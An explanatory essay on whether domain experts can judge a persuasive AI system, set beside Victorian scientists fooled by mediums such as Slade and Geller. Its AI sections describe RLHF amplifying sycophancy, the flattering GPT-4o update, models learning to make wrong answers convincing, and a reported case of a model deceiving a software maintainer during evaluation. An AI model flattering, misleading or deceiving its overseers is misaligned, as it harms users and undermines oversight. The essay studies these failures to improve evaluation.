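# Why domain experts can be poor judges of a persuasive AI system

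## Judging a system that may be persuading its judge

In expert review, people with deep knowledge of a subject, called domain experts, assess an AI system by examining its output on that subject. For example, a physician reads a chatbot's medical advice, or an engineer reads the code it wrote. Domain experts are also overseers when their judgement decides whether the system, or a piece of its work, goes into use. The term "overseer" covers anyone with that power. Developers and public bodies rely on expert review because a lay reader often cannot tell a sound technical answer from a merely plausible one.

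Training rewards many AI systems for answers that people approve of, so their output may please or convince a reviewer for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Scientists faced a comparable difficulty in the second half of the nineteenth century, when chemists, physicists and naturalists investigated spiritualist mediums, who claimed to produce messages or physical effects from spirits. Some of the most eminent scientists were convinced by effects that a conjuror could produce. Both cases raise the question of whether technical expertise protects a judge from persuasion and flattery.

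### Who does the judging

The first people to judge a language model are the raters whose choices supply its training data. Three widely used collections of these choices come from raters who were not selected for knowledge of the subject under discussion. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from the public, who type a request and pick the better of two answers. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

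OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on a new version of ChatGPT before release: automated tests, safety tests, attempts by internal and external testers to provoke bad behaviour, long hands-on sessions by in-house experts, and a trial on a small share of users. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its role in its *Incident Report* (2026) as finding risks in the most capable models before they reach the public. Developers give AISI versions with some safety filters switched off so that it can measure what the models can do.

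The last group of judges consists of experts who use the system in their own jobs and never sign a report on it. A doctor who follows its suggestion about a dose, or a lawyer who files its draft, has accepted its work, usually alone and within minutes.

### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer first collects comparisons: a person sees two answers to one request and picks the better. Because nobody can rate the millions of answers that training requires, the developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual formula the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

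P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the final step, the developer tunes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the tuning favors high scores.

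Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this procedure does to a small bias in the raters. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60 times in 100. The reward model then gives agreement an advantage of about 0.41. If the untuned model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, tuning raises that share to about 27% with β at 1 and about 65% with β at 5. If raters instead favour the correction 60 to 40, tuning with β at 5 cuts agreement to about 3%.

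So the optimisation amplifies the raters' bias, whether that bias favours agreeing with the false belief or correcting it. If the model never agreed with the belief, the optimisation has no agreement to amplify. The direction of the bias depends on the strength of each preference as well as the number of raters who hold it, so a few comparisons that overwhelmingly favour the correction can outweigh many that narrowly favour agreement.

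To measure how often reward models score agreement with a mistake above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept only the top scorer, a substitute for tuning that takes less compute. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but a minority of 30 to 40% is large for a system that answers the public all day.

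The same paper suggests two possible explanations for the bias. Raters may reward an answer because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the request and grades the answer. The paper does not test this, but a professional who asks a system a question and then decides whether to trust the reply is in that position.

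Other evidence suggests that the raters' own taste for agreement is mild. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer in the three collections of human choices described above was more agreeable than its rival, less agreeable, or equally so. Ties were the most common result in all three. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was right, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. The collections differed when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals and personal relations, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

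These figures weaken the idea that people simply like flattery and models learn to supply it. They are still consistent with the mathematics, since the mechanism requires only a modest bias on some questions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices without training a model on them. How much sycophancy ordinary rater data produces in a finished product remains uncertain.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

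The pre-release checks did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some in-house testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them named sycophancy as the problem. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, launched the update, and began to withdraw it within days. It has since said that launching was the wrong decision. The testers were specialists in how models behave, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a physician or an engineer would have noticed more.

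### Persuasion, flattery and deception

Persuasion is communication that moves a person towards a belief or a decision, whether or not the belief is true. A valid proof can persuade someone, and so can a confident, well-written error. Flattery is the narrower practice of telling people that they, or the views they already hold, are right. Deception in the full sense means producing a false belief in order to get something.

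A system can persuade or flatter without it or its makers intending to. If agreeable answers score well, tuning makes them more frequent. Developers often replace human raters with an AI judge that grades answers against written criteria. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write such criteria for qualities like supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views". A small model trained on criteria that stressed these qualities wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under criteria that stressed the opposite qualities. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to show one, but it appeared for all 20.

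Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval through RLHF also makes its wrong answers more convincing. They paid people to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each. In one version of the experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards, although the model had become no more accurate. The evaluators complained of invented evidence and of arguments that were coherent but false.

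That result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the stories. Under those conditions, training could reward only plausible arguments. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gain in reward no longer came at the expense of the truth. They repaired only one of the study's settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original study can still illustrate the narrower point that, when a system has no way to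 find the right answer, training it on approval can only teach it to appear correct.

There is also a real case of an AI system using deception to pursue a goal. In July 2026, a model under evaluation at AISI tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept a harmful change, and people stopped it. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the model pursuing its task. AISI has not determined how far the model took the situation for a fictional test, so it remains partly unclear whether the model intended to deceive.

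An overseer needs different precautions against flattery, persuasion and goal-directed deception. Flattery exploits what the judge already thinks, so a judge with correct views is less vulnerable to it on matters of fact, though perhaps not when the praise is for the judge's own work. Persuasion can lead a judge to abandon a correct view. A deceiver with a goal can watch which checks the judge makes and work around them, as fraudulent mediums routinely did.

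### The medium and the sitting

Modern spiritualism dates from March 1848, when Margaret and Kate Fox, aged 14 and 8, began exchanging signals with unexplained raps in their home at Hydesville, New York State. Their mother proposed a code of two raps for yes and silence for no. Psi Encyclopedia's *Psychical Research before 1882* traces the fashion's spread across the United States and into Europe. The encyclopedia belongs to the Society for Psychical Research, founded in England in 1882 to study such claims, and the article is sympathetic to mediums.

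A session with a medium was a sitting, or séance. The people who attended, called sitters, usually sat around a table with their hands on it. Someone asked the spirits a question, and the answer came as raps or tilts of the table. For longer messages, a sitter recited the alphabet and a rap marked each letter of the message. Some mediums wrote or spoke in a trance. Some used cold reading, which means seeming to know a stranger by making general statements that the listener fits to their own life.

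Psi Encyclopedia's list of investigators includes the chemists Robert Hare and William Crookes, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, the telegraph engineer Cromwell Varley, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who conceived natural selection independently of Darwin. It says these men knew the tricks of charlatans and worked with their usual professional care.

But they did so largely on the medium's terms. The medium commonly decided how much light the room had, where people sat, whose hands they held and when anything would happen. According to Psi Encyclopedia, even the best mediums often produced nothing when conditions were not "harmonious", and impatient researchers took such failures for signs of fraud. The article offers this as a defence of the mediums, but it doesn't work as a rule of evidence, because an investigator who accepts it can record only successes. It also makes close inspection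 a breach of harmony, so the most careful sitter gets the blame when nothing happens.

### Writing on a slate

Slate-writing needed only a school slate in a wooden frame, a crumb of slate pencil and an ordinary table. Henry Slade, an American medium whose sitters included physicists, made it famous. It appealed to people partly because it could be done in a lit room, where the sitter seemed free to watch everything.

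From the sitter's point of view, the medium handed him a slate and invited him to wipe it and check that both sides were blank. The medium then laid a crumb of pencil on the slate, slid it under the table and pressed it against the underside of the tabletop with one hand. His other hand lay in full view on the table, touching the sitter's. After a pause, the sitter heard scratching, then a few taps to signal the end. The medium drew out the slate, which now had a message on it in clear handwriting.

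One way a medium could fake spirit writing was to write the message on a slate before the sitter arrived. A few pious lines about the afterlife would suit almost anyone. He left the slate within reach, against a table leg or beside his chair, with the written side turned away. As an identical clean slate went under the table, he swapped it for the prepared one, perhaps while a question or a sudden knock distracted the sitter. He then scratched the frame with a fingernail to imitate the sound of the spirit's pencil.

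The medium could not prepare a message in advance for a question that the sitter thought of on the spot. To answer one, the medium wrote a word or two unseen with a tiny piece of chalk or pencil held between the fingers that supported the slate. Slade is said to have used the fingers of either hand, his toes and his mouth at various times.

The sitter had checked that the slate was clean and that one of the medium's hands stayed still. But he had not marked the slate, so he could not know that the one he got back was the one he had wiped. He also had not searched for other slates, kept the slate in sight, or looked at the medium's other hand under the table. Closing one of these gaps would not have been enough, because the medium could choose his method after seeing what the sitter was watching. If the slate was marked, the medium could not swap it but could still use hidden chalk. If the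 sitter asked to look under the table, the medium might say that the spirits had withdrawn.

A geologist could have named the quarry the slate came from, and a chemist could have analysed the pencil, but that knowledge would not have helped either of them tell whether there were two slates.

### Four views of the expert judge

The same is less clearly true of a physician who reads an AI system's medical advice, because the advice is about the physician's own field. One view is that scientific training makes people more vulnerable to deception, because it accustoms them to studying things that don't try to deceive them. Another is that knowing the subject does protect people, because someone who knows the right answer is hard to talk out of it. A third is that AI systems and mediums differ too much, in what they do and in how people can test them, for the comparison to be very useful. A fourth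 is that who judges matters less than what procedure the judge has to follow and who controls the conditions.

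## The case that scientific training leaves people open to deceivers

In November 1877 the slate-writing medium Henry Slade held sittings with professors in Leipzig, hosted by the astrophysicist Johann Karl Friedrich Zöllner. Psi Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Wundt* lists the other investigators as the physicist Wilhelm Weber (known for his work on electricity and magnetism), the mathematician Wilhelm Scheibner, and Gustav Theodor Fechner. Fechner had been a professor of physics before he founded psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation varies with its physical cause. The zoologist Ray Lankester had exposed Slade in London the year before, but Zöllner concluded that the phenomena were genuine and published long reports on them.

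Zöllner wanted to test his theory that space might have a fourth dimension in which spirits could act. In ordinary space nobody can tie a knot in a closed loop of cord without cutting it, but a fourth dimension would give the cord room to pass around itself. In December 1877 he joined the ends of a cord, sealed the join with wax, and held the seal on the table under his thumbs while the rest of the loop hung in his lap. Within minutes the loop had four knots, which Zöllner took as support for his theory. The seal guarded against someone untying the ends and rejoining them, but not against someone substituting a second cord, knotted beforehand and carrying an imitation of the seal.

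The next spring Zöllner set the spirits the harder task of linking two solid wooden rings, which no sleight of hand could do without leaving a cut. The rings stayed unlinked but turned up around the leg of a small table, and Zöllner counted that as a success too. This result was harder to check than linked rings, which anyone could have examined afterwards, because judging it required knowing exactly what had happened in the room.

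### Wundt's open letter

Wilhelm Wundt, who was about to found Leipzig's institute of experimental psychology, accepted an invitation to one sitting and left after half an hour. Zöllner reported only that Wundt was unconvinced. The philosopher Hermann Ulrici, who favoured research on mediums, then asked in a footnote for Wundt's reasons. Wundt replied in 1879 with an open letter, which appeared in English as *Spiritualism as a Scientific Question*.

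Ulrici had relied on the eminence of the Leipzig witnesses. Wundt answered that a scientist's authority does not extend to things outside his knowledge, and that physicists were especially badly placed to judge a medium. Scientific work presupposes that its objects do not deceive. A physicist can accept what a magnet does and go straight on to explaining it, because a magnet cannot try to mislead him. At Leipzig the physicists extended that trust to Slade, the medium. When a compass needle moved in his presence, a lawyer would have searched his sleeves for a magnet, but the physicists marvelled at what the movement implied about molecular currents, the tiny electric currents by which physicists of the time explained magnetism.

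The physicists had the relevant knowledge. Weber had spent decades measuring magnetic forces and knew that a magnet moves a compass needle. According to Wundt, it did not occur to the physicists that Slade might be carrying a magnet. If Wundt was right, deep knowledge of a subject does not protect a judge unless something prompts the judge to use it to scrutinize whoever supplies the evidence. In the same way, a physician who knows the safe dose of a drug could miss a wrong dose in a well-written recommendation.

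Wundt had no magnet to show, however, and much of his letter made other arguments. He said that the phenomena, if genuine, would mean a flaw in causality, and that belief in them did moral harm whether or not they were real. No evidence could have changed that position. He also held that only sceptical conjurors were competent to investigate mediums, yet he dismissed a court conjuror who had vouched for Slade. Psi Encyclopedia, which is hostile to Wundt, quotes a private letter in which Fechner protested that Wundt would then have to reject every other conjuror too. Fechner complained that Wundt had not answered the question "who, then, is supposed to investigate?"

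There are other explanations for what happened at Leipzig. In 1887 the American psychologist George Fullerton, who had visited Wundt and Fechner, reported that Wundt thought Zöllner had been mentally ill and Fechner's eyesight was too poor for his observations to count. Fechner complained that Fullerton had badly misrepresented his statements, so Fullerton's account is open to doubt. But if Wundt did say this, he was blaming the two men's infirmities rather than the habits of their profession. Wundt was a trained physiologist himself, and he was not persuaded after spending half an hour with Slade.

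### An opponent that bluffs

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the argument more general. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he pictured the scientist as playing a game against disorder, and asked what kind of devil disorder is. A Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw good and evil as rival powers, is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes it as soon as anyone begins to discover it. An Augustinian devil, named after the theologian who held that evil is only the absence of good, is a measure of our own weakness. It may take all our resources to understand, but once we understand it, it does not change its ways to confuse us again.

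Wiener held that inanimate nature is a devil of the Augustinian kind, which does not adapt to the physicist's methods. A physicist can therefore repeat an experiment as often as necessary, so his achievements depend on his best moments. A chess player depends more on his worst moments, because one careless move can lose a game. Wiener wrote that regarding nature as an honourable enemy makes the scientist effective but also tends to make him "the dupe of unprincipled people in war and in politics". Wiener did not mention mediums, but his description of unprincipled people would fit Slade.

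In a later chapter Wiener defended the same trait. He argued that a scientist has to be naive, even deliberately naive, because someone who approached nature like a detective would waste most of his time looking for tricks that nobody was playing. He called this naivety a professional adaptation, not a defect. His argument is stronger than Wundt's because it explains why good scientists would keep a habit that exposes them to fraud. It also implies that teaching researchers to distrust everything would damage their research.

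Wiener allowed that living things are a harder case. A germ may mutate just when medicine seems to have conquered it, as though it meant to send the doctors back to the start. Training a language model on human approval is more like this than like a game against a bluffing opponent. If raters reliably notice some errors and overlook others, training reduces the errors they notice much more than the ones they overlook. The errors left for an overseer of the finished system therefore tend to be the kind that raters missed.

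### Specific expertise and the Houdini rule

In an essay for Skeptic, the magician James Randi drew the same contrast between bacteria or crystals, which do not set out to fool the person studying them, and motivated human beings, who do. He thought scientific training often keeps people from considering that they might be tricked. But he was more hopeful than Wiener about a remedy, writing that any scientist can learn to design tests for simple tricks and that the resulting alertness seems to be permanent.

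One of Randi's examples is Lulu Hurst, a teenager from Georgia who in the 1880s appeared to overpower strong men on stage. Two men gripped a broomstick at one end, with their hands close together, and held it level. Hurst put a finger under the far tip and asked them to push it down, which they could not do because their grip gave them almost no leverage there. Randi says, without giving a source, that Hurst fooled the physicists Oliver Lodge and William Crookes because they were outside their field. But levers are elementary physics. If the story is true, the experts had the knowledge and did not apply it, as with the compass needle.

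Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the main problem is specialisation, because training rarely prepares scientists to evaluate claims outside their own field. Anyone deciding whom to trust, she says, should ask who has the expertise a particular claim requires. Her 2024 Scientific American essay, *In Matters of Scientific Debate, Follow the Houdini Rule*, is named after Harry Houdini, the magician who identified the medium "Margery's" effects as tricks while scientists on the same committee were apparently leaning towards accepting them. Her other examples include William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and used his standing to promote eugenics, and John Clauser, a laureate in quantum physics who rejects the scientific consensus on climate change. She does not suggest that anyone tricked either man, and her argument does not depend on deception.

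Oreskes and Wundt therefore give different advice about expert review. By Oreskes's rule, a physician is the right person to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound, but the reviewers might need someone else to judge whether its manner is misleading. On Wundt's argument, scientific training may itself make the reviewer too trusting. Testing that stronger claim would require putting scientists and lay people in front of the same deceiver and counting how many in each group he fools. The Leipzig sittings included no such comparison, so we know that Slade could impress eminent physicists but not whether lay people would have been harder to impress.

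### Uri Geller at the Stanford Research Institute

In August 1973 the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff tested Uri Geller, an Israeli nightclub performer famous for reading minds and bending spoons. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, and *Nature* published their paper in October 1974. In the main experiment, Geller tried 13 times over seven days to copy drawings he could not see.

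For most attempts, Geller sat in a double-walled steel room with locked inner and outer doors. An audio line carried sound out of the room but not into it. The experimenters usually chose a target only after shutting him in. Sometimes they opened a dictionary at random and drew the first word that could be pictured, and sometimes they obtained a drawing from SRI scientists outside their team. For the last three attempts, they put him in a copper-screen cage that weakened radio signals by 120 decibels over a wide range of frequencies. Geller did not know who was choosing the target or how. After a few minutes to half an hour, he either submitted a drawing or passed.

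Geller submitted drawings in ten of the 13 attempts. Two SRI scientists who had taken no other part in the research each correctly matched all ten drawings to their targets. A judge matching at random would do that about once in 3.6 million tries. In a separate test, an experimenter shook a die inside a closed steel box, and Geller wrote down which face was up. He passed on two of the ten trials and was right on the other eight, which a guesser would achieve about once in 1.7 million tries.

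Geller also failed under some conditions. He declined to answer when an outside scientist had made the drawing, locked it in the steel room before Geller arrived, and then left the area. He also declined twice while the experimenters were trying to record his brain waves. In another series, SRI staff sealed 100 drawings in double envelopes with black cardboard, and on each of three days he declined to match any of his own drawings to an envelope. The drawings he made on those days fitted the targets no better than chance. Targ and Puthoff reported these failures openly. They treated them as clues that the ability might depend on someone nearby knowing the target, or on there being few possible targets, but the same conditions could also have defeated a trick.

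The tiny probabilities in the paper rule out luck, but they do not help to choose between a psychic power and a trick, because either could produce a run of correct answers. Suppose that before the die test someone gives a reliable trick a 1% chance, a reliable psychic power a one-in-a-million chance, and guessing the rest. After eight correct answers, the chance that Geller was guessing falls below 0.01%, but a trick is still 10,000 times as likely as a power. Geller was also free to pass. This gives no advantage to someone who is guessing, but a performer whose method works only some of the time can hide every failure by passing.

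*Nature* printed an editorial beside the paper expressing unusually strong reservations. Time's *New Flap over Uri* reported that the editors called the work "weak in design and presentation", its details "disconcertingly vague" and some of its methods "naive". They had sent it back for changes and then decided to publish. Their reasons were that two qualified scientists had submitted it with the backing of a major institute, that the subject deserved investigation, and that other researchers could then judge its quality.

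In the same week, *New Scientist* published a 16-page investigation by Joseph Hanlon, a physicist who had at first been somewhat inclined to believe in Geller. Hanlon collected reports of Geller cheating on television and with journalists, and criticised the SRI controls. He suggested that Geller's sponsor, a doctor with 56 patents, mostly in medical electronics, might have hidden a radio receiver in one of Geller's teeth. Nobody found one, and the copper cage should have weakened any signal to it during the last three attempts, in all of which Geller produced a drawing. Hanlon's doubts about the die test were also indirect, since he reasoned that experimenters who had controlled the other tests badly had probably controlled this one badly too.

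The paper also described nine tests of Pat Price, a former police commissioner who tried to describe places that some of the experimenters were visiting at the time. Five judges matched his descriptions with the places and got 24 of 45 right, where guessing would have given about five. In *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, Marks and Kammann (1978) objected that the transcripts contained incidental clues to the order of the visits. Puthoff and Targ, with the psychologist Charles Tart, replied in 1980 that after they removed such clues, a new judge still matched the transcripts successfully. In a book published that year, Marks and Kammann proposed that Geller could have seen some of the drawings through a cable hole in the wall of the steel room.

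No one has established how Geller got his results. The case for a trick rests on his record, on the gaps in the controls, and on the failure of such effects to appear reliably elsewhere. Marks (1986), in *Investigating the Paranormal*, wrote that research on the paranormal had yet to produce a single repeatable finding. The episode also supports Wundt's argument less strongly than it first appears to, because some of what went wrong at SRI may have come from poor scientific practice rather than from habits that make good science possible. Clues left in a transcript are an ordinary flaw that can occur without a deceiver, and *Nature*'s editors had complained of a lack of skill.

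### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described hiring an actor, Michael Fox, to lecture professional educators on game theory and the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The script they gave him consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes, and he delivered it with warmth and assurance. Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011) places the first performance at a continuing-education conference at Lake Tahoe.

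Three groups, of 11, 11 and 33 people, heard the talk. According to Armstrong (1980), these highly educated social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators said in a questionnaire that they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

Critics soon questioned what the questionnaire had measured. Several items covered things an actor can supply, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject and presented the material in an interesting way. A commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* noted that some listeners had also written remarks like "Too intellectual a presentation", which may have been a polite way of admitting that they had not followed it. The study had no control group. Its questionnaire also had no item on whether the listeners had learned anything, so the study could not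 show that they thought they had.

Ware conceded this last point when he helped run a better experiment. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and the actor delivered each version once in an expressive, humorous style and once in a flat one. The researchers randomly assigned groups of students to the lectures. The 207 students in the analysis rated the lecture they had seen and then took a 26-question test on the topic.

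| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

The students rated the lecture with the most content well above the others when the delivery was flat. When the delivery was expressive, their ratings barely changed with the amount of content, although their test scores fell as content was removed. Expressive delivery therefore made the ratings a poor guide to how much a lecture contained. It also raised test scores at every level of content, so the students had some reason to prefer it.

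Four decades later, Peer and Babad showed the original film to several samples of students and again obtained high ratings (*The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, 2014). They removed the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions and warned students against agreeing automatically, and the ratings stayed favourable (Kurtz, *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, 2014). They also tried the film on graduate students who had studied game theory. They then asked whether the viewers had learned anything, which the 1973 study had not asked, and almost all of the students said no.

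The original audience consisted of experts in education and mental health rather than game theory, so their reaction is weak evidence of how domain experts judge material in their own field. The replication points to a narrower problem, which is that the same viewers could praise a talk and know that it had taught them nothing, and the researchers' questions determined which of these they found out. A physician who rates a chatbot's answer as clear and helpful may likewise doubt its accuracy but not report this because the form has no question about it.

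### Which mechanisms the cases support

The cases best support the idea that scientists build controls against noise and leave gaps that an opponent can use. Targ and Puthoff could state how much their copper screen weakened radio waves at several frequencies, yet they let Geller decide after each attempt whether to submit an answer. They did consider cheating, so they locked him away before choosing most targets. But the psychologist Ray Hyman wrote that they also treated their subject as "a full-fledged collaborator", and a deceiver can exploit a collaborator's say in the conditions. His review, *Psychics and Scientists*, places them in a line of physicists going back to Crookes and Zöllner. Zöllner gave up the same kind of control when he asked for linked rings and accepted rings on a table leg instead.

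It is harder to show that theory drew the scientists' attention away from fraud. Zöllner was already interested in the fourth dimension before his sittings and chose cords and rings because they were relevant to it, so a theory clearly shaped what he looked at. Whether he would have searched Slade more carefully without one is conjecture. In the Geller case, the timing counts against this explanation. Puthoff and Targ did propose that very low-frequency radio waves might carry the information, but they did so in *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*, published in 1976, after the tests.

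The scientists' reputations influenced other people. Ulrici relied on the Leipzig professors' reputations, and *Nature*'s editors counted Targ and Puthoff's qualifications as a reason to print a paper whose methods they criticised. None of the records measures whether eminence also made the investigators themselves overconfident, so this remains a guess. The deceiver's reputation may matter less than it seems, at least for winning praise, since the students in Peer and Babad's study liked Dr Fox just as well without his credentials.

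Several of these scientists may have stood by their claims because they had committed themselves in print. After two senior scientists rejected Crookes's papers on the medium Daniel Dunglas Home, he published his findings in a journal he edited, and according to an article in *Zetetic Scholar No 01* he refused for the rest of his life to retract any of them. In his preface to the 2004 edition of Targ and Puthoff's *Mind-Reach*, Puthoff still described remote viewing, the ability they had tested in Price, as a real human faculty. A critic in The New York Review of Books observed that the pair's fame rested mainly on having validated Geller, so they had a good deal to lose. But a scientist may also stand by a published claim because he still finds the evidence convincing. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often scientists who were equally impressed, but never put their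 names to a report, later changed their minds.

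## The case that knowing the subject does protect

A domain expert can check a claim against the subject itself, whereas a lay person mostly has to decide whether to trust whoever is making it. A physician who knows the highest safe dose of a drug can reject a dose ten times as large, however persuasive the recommendation sounds. Some nineteenth-century scientists checked séance claims in a similar way and worked out what was really happening.

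### Faraday and the turning tables

In 1853 table-turning was a craze in Britain. People sat with their hands on a table and felt it begin to move. They credited electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. Michael Faraday, the most celebrated experimenter on electricity of his day, thought the sitters were pushing the table without knowing it. In a letter of 28 June, *Faraday to the Editor of the Times*, he described how he had tested this.

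He first had to show that his apparatus would not interfere with the effect. He tied plates of sandpaper, glass, clay, tinfoil, cardboard, rubber, wood and other materials into a stack and put it on the table under a sitter's hands. The table turned exactly as it had without the stack, so nobody could object that an instrument made of these materials had blocked the force.

Next Faraday needed to find out whether the table moved the hands or the hands moved the table. The sitter's hands rested on a piece of cardboard that could slide over the tabletop. He pivoted a light lever on the table, attached its short arm to the cardboard, and left the long arm sticking out as a pointer. If the table moved left before the hands did, it would carry the pivot along and the pointer would go left. If the hands pushed the cardboard left while the table stood still, the pointer would swing right.

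When the sitters could not see the pointer, it wavered, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Even when the table stayed still, their hands were pushing in the direction they wanted it to go. When they could see the pointer, it held steady and the table stopped turning, even if they kept hoping for movement until they were worn out. Faraday thought that pressing for so long numbed their fingers, so they did not notice the sideways force building up. The physiologist William Carpenter called such movements "ideo-motor", meaning that an idea produces them without any act of will.

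Faraday's expertise clearly helped him here, because whether the hands or the table moved first is a question of mechanics. He had made up his mind beforehand, but he built an instrument that could have proved him wrong. However, nobody was trying to deceive him. He described his sitters as honourable and candid. A cheat could have kept both hands still and pushed the table with a knee, and the instrument's pointer would have shown the table moving first.

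### Lankester seizes the slate

Ray Lankester, professor of zoology at University College London, did face a deceiver, Henry Slade. He visited Slade twice in one week in September 1876, the year before Zöllner's sittings in Leipzig, and described both visits in a letter that The Times printed as *A Spirit-Medium*.

On the Monday, Lankester pretended to be agitated and full of belief, and watched closely. After showing him a clean slate, Slade usually delayed putting it in position for the spirits. He made excuses, bit the pencil, and cleared his throat with a peculiar grating noise. Three times Lankester heard a pencil moving across a slate, and twice he saw Slade's arm moving from side to side as if writing. The first message came without this delay, and was shorter and less well written than the others. Lankester concluded that Slade had written it with a finger of the hand holding the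 slate, and had written the longer ones on his knee, behind the edge of the table.

If so, the writing would already be on the slate when Slade declared it blank. Lankester explained the trick and his plan to expose it in a letter to Serjeant Cox, the friend who had urged him to visit Slade. On the Friday he returned with a friend, Dr H. B. Donkin. After the usual delay, Slade declared the slate blank and offered to let Lankester hold it against the table. Lankester snatched it away before the spirits were supposed to have written anything, and found the message already there.

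Lankester's scientific training probably played a part in this, though his knowledge of animals did not. He noticed a pattern, proposed a cause, and wrote down his prediction before he tested it. This counts against Wundt's view that scientific habits leave people helpless against a medium. But Lankester was already hostile to spiritualism when he arrived, so suspicion may have helped him as much as method. He also reported that Carpenter, already a well-known critic of spiritualism, had confessed to being "very much shaken" by what he saw with Slade.

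### How many scientists were fooled?

A few successes or failures cannot show how easily scientists were fooled. To compare them with lay people, one would need to know how many people in each group sat with mediums and how many of those came away convinced. No one appears to have collected these figures. Ten converts would be alarming if 20 scientists had attended sittings, but much less so if 1,000 had.

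The missing cases probably include more sceptics than believers. A scientist who saw nothing impressive had little reason to go back or to publish. Alfred Russel Wallace arranged sittings with the medium Agnes Guppy every Friday for most of a year and wrote a book defending spiritualism. The biologist Thomas Huxley declined Wallace's invitation to a sitting because he had more interesting things to investigate. Such a refusal doesn't show how well scientists judged mediums. Mediums also had some influence over who attended. Carpenter remarked in *Psychological Curiosities of Spiritualism* (1877) that they seemed less willing than before to admit scientific inquirers.

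Wallace wrote that nobody who had examined the facts in detail had denied their reality. According to Efram Sera-Shriar's *Alfred Russel Wallace*, a chapter in the book *Psychic Investigators*, he dismissed Faraday's conclusion because Faraday had not attended enough séances. That standard excluded anyone who decided early on that the effects were not genuine and stopped going. Carpenter, on the other side, claimed that, as far as he knew, no noted American scientist had joined the spiritualists since the death of the chemist Robert Hare.

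The historian Richard Noakes writes in *Haunted Thoughts of the Careful Experimentalist* that Wallace, Crookes and Zöllner convinced only a minority of their scientific peers. This is the best available evidence that most scientists resisted. But it mainly concerns people who read about the phenomena, and it is easier to doubt a written report than to explain a table that has just risen in front of you. Historians' interests can also distort the picture. Christine Ferguson observes that scholars have documented the links between Victorian science and spiritualism so thoroughly that the connection is almost a truism. Such research naturally brings to light the scientists who took an interest in spiritualism, rather than those who attended a séance and were bored.

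### Investigators who expected tricks

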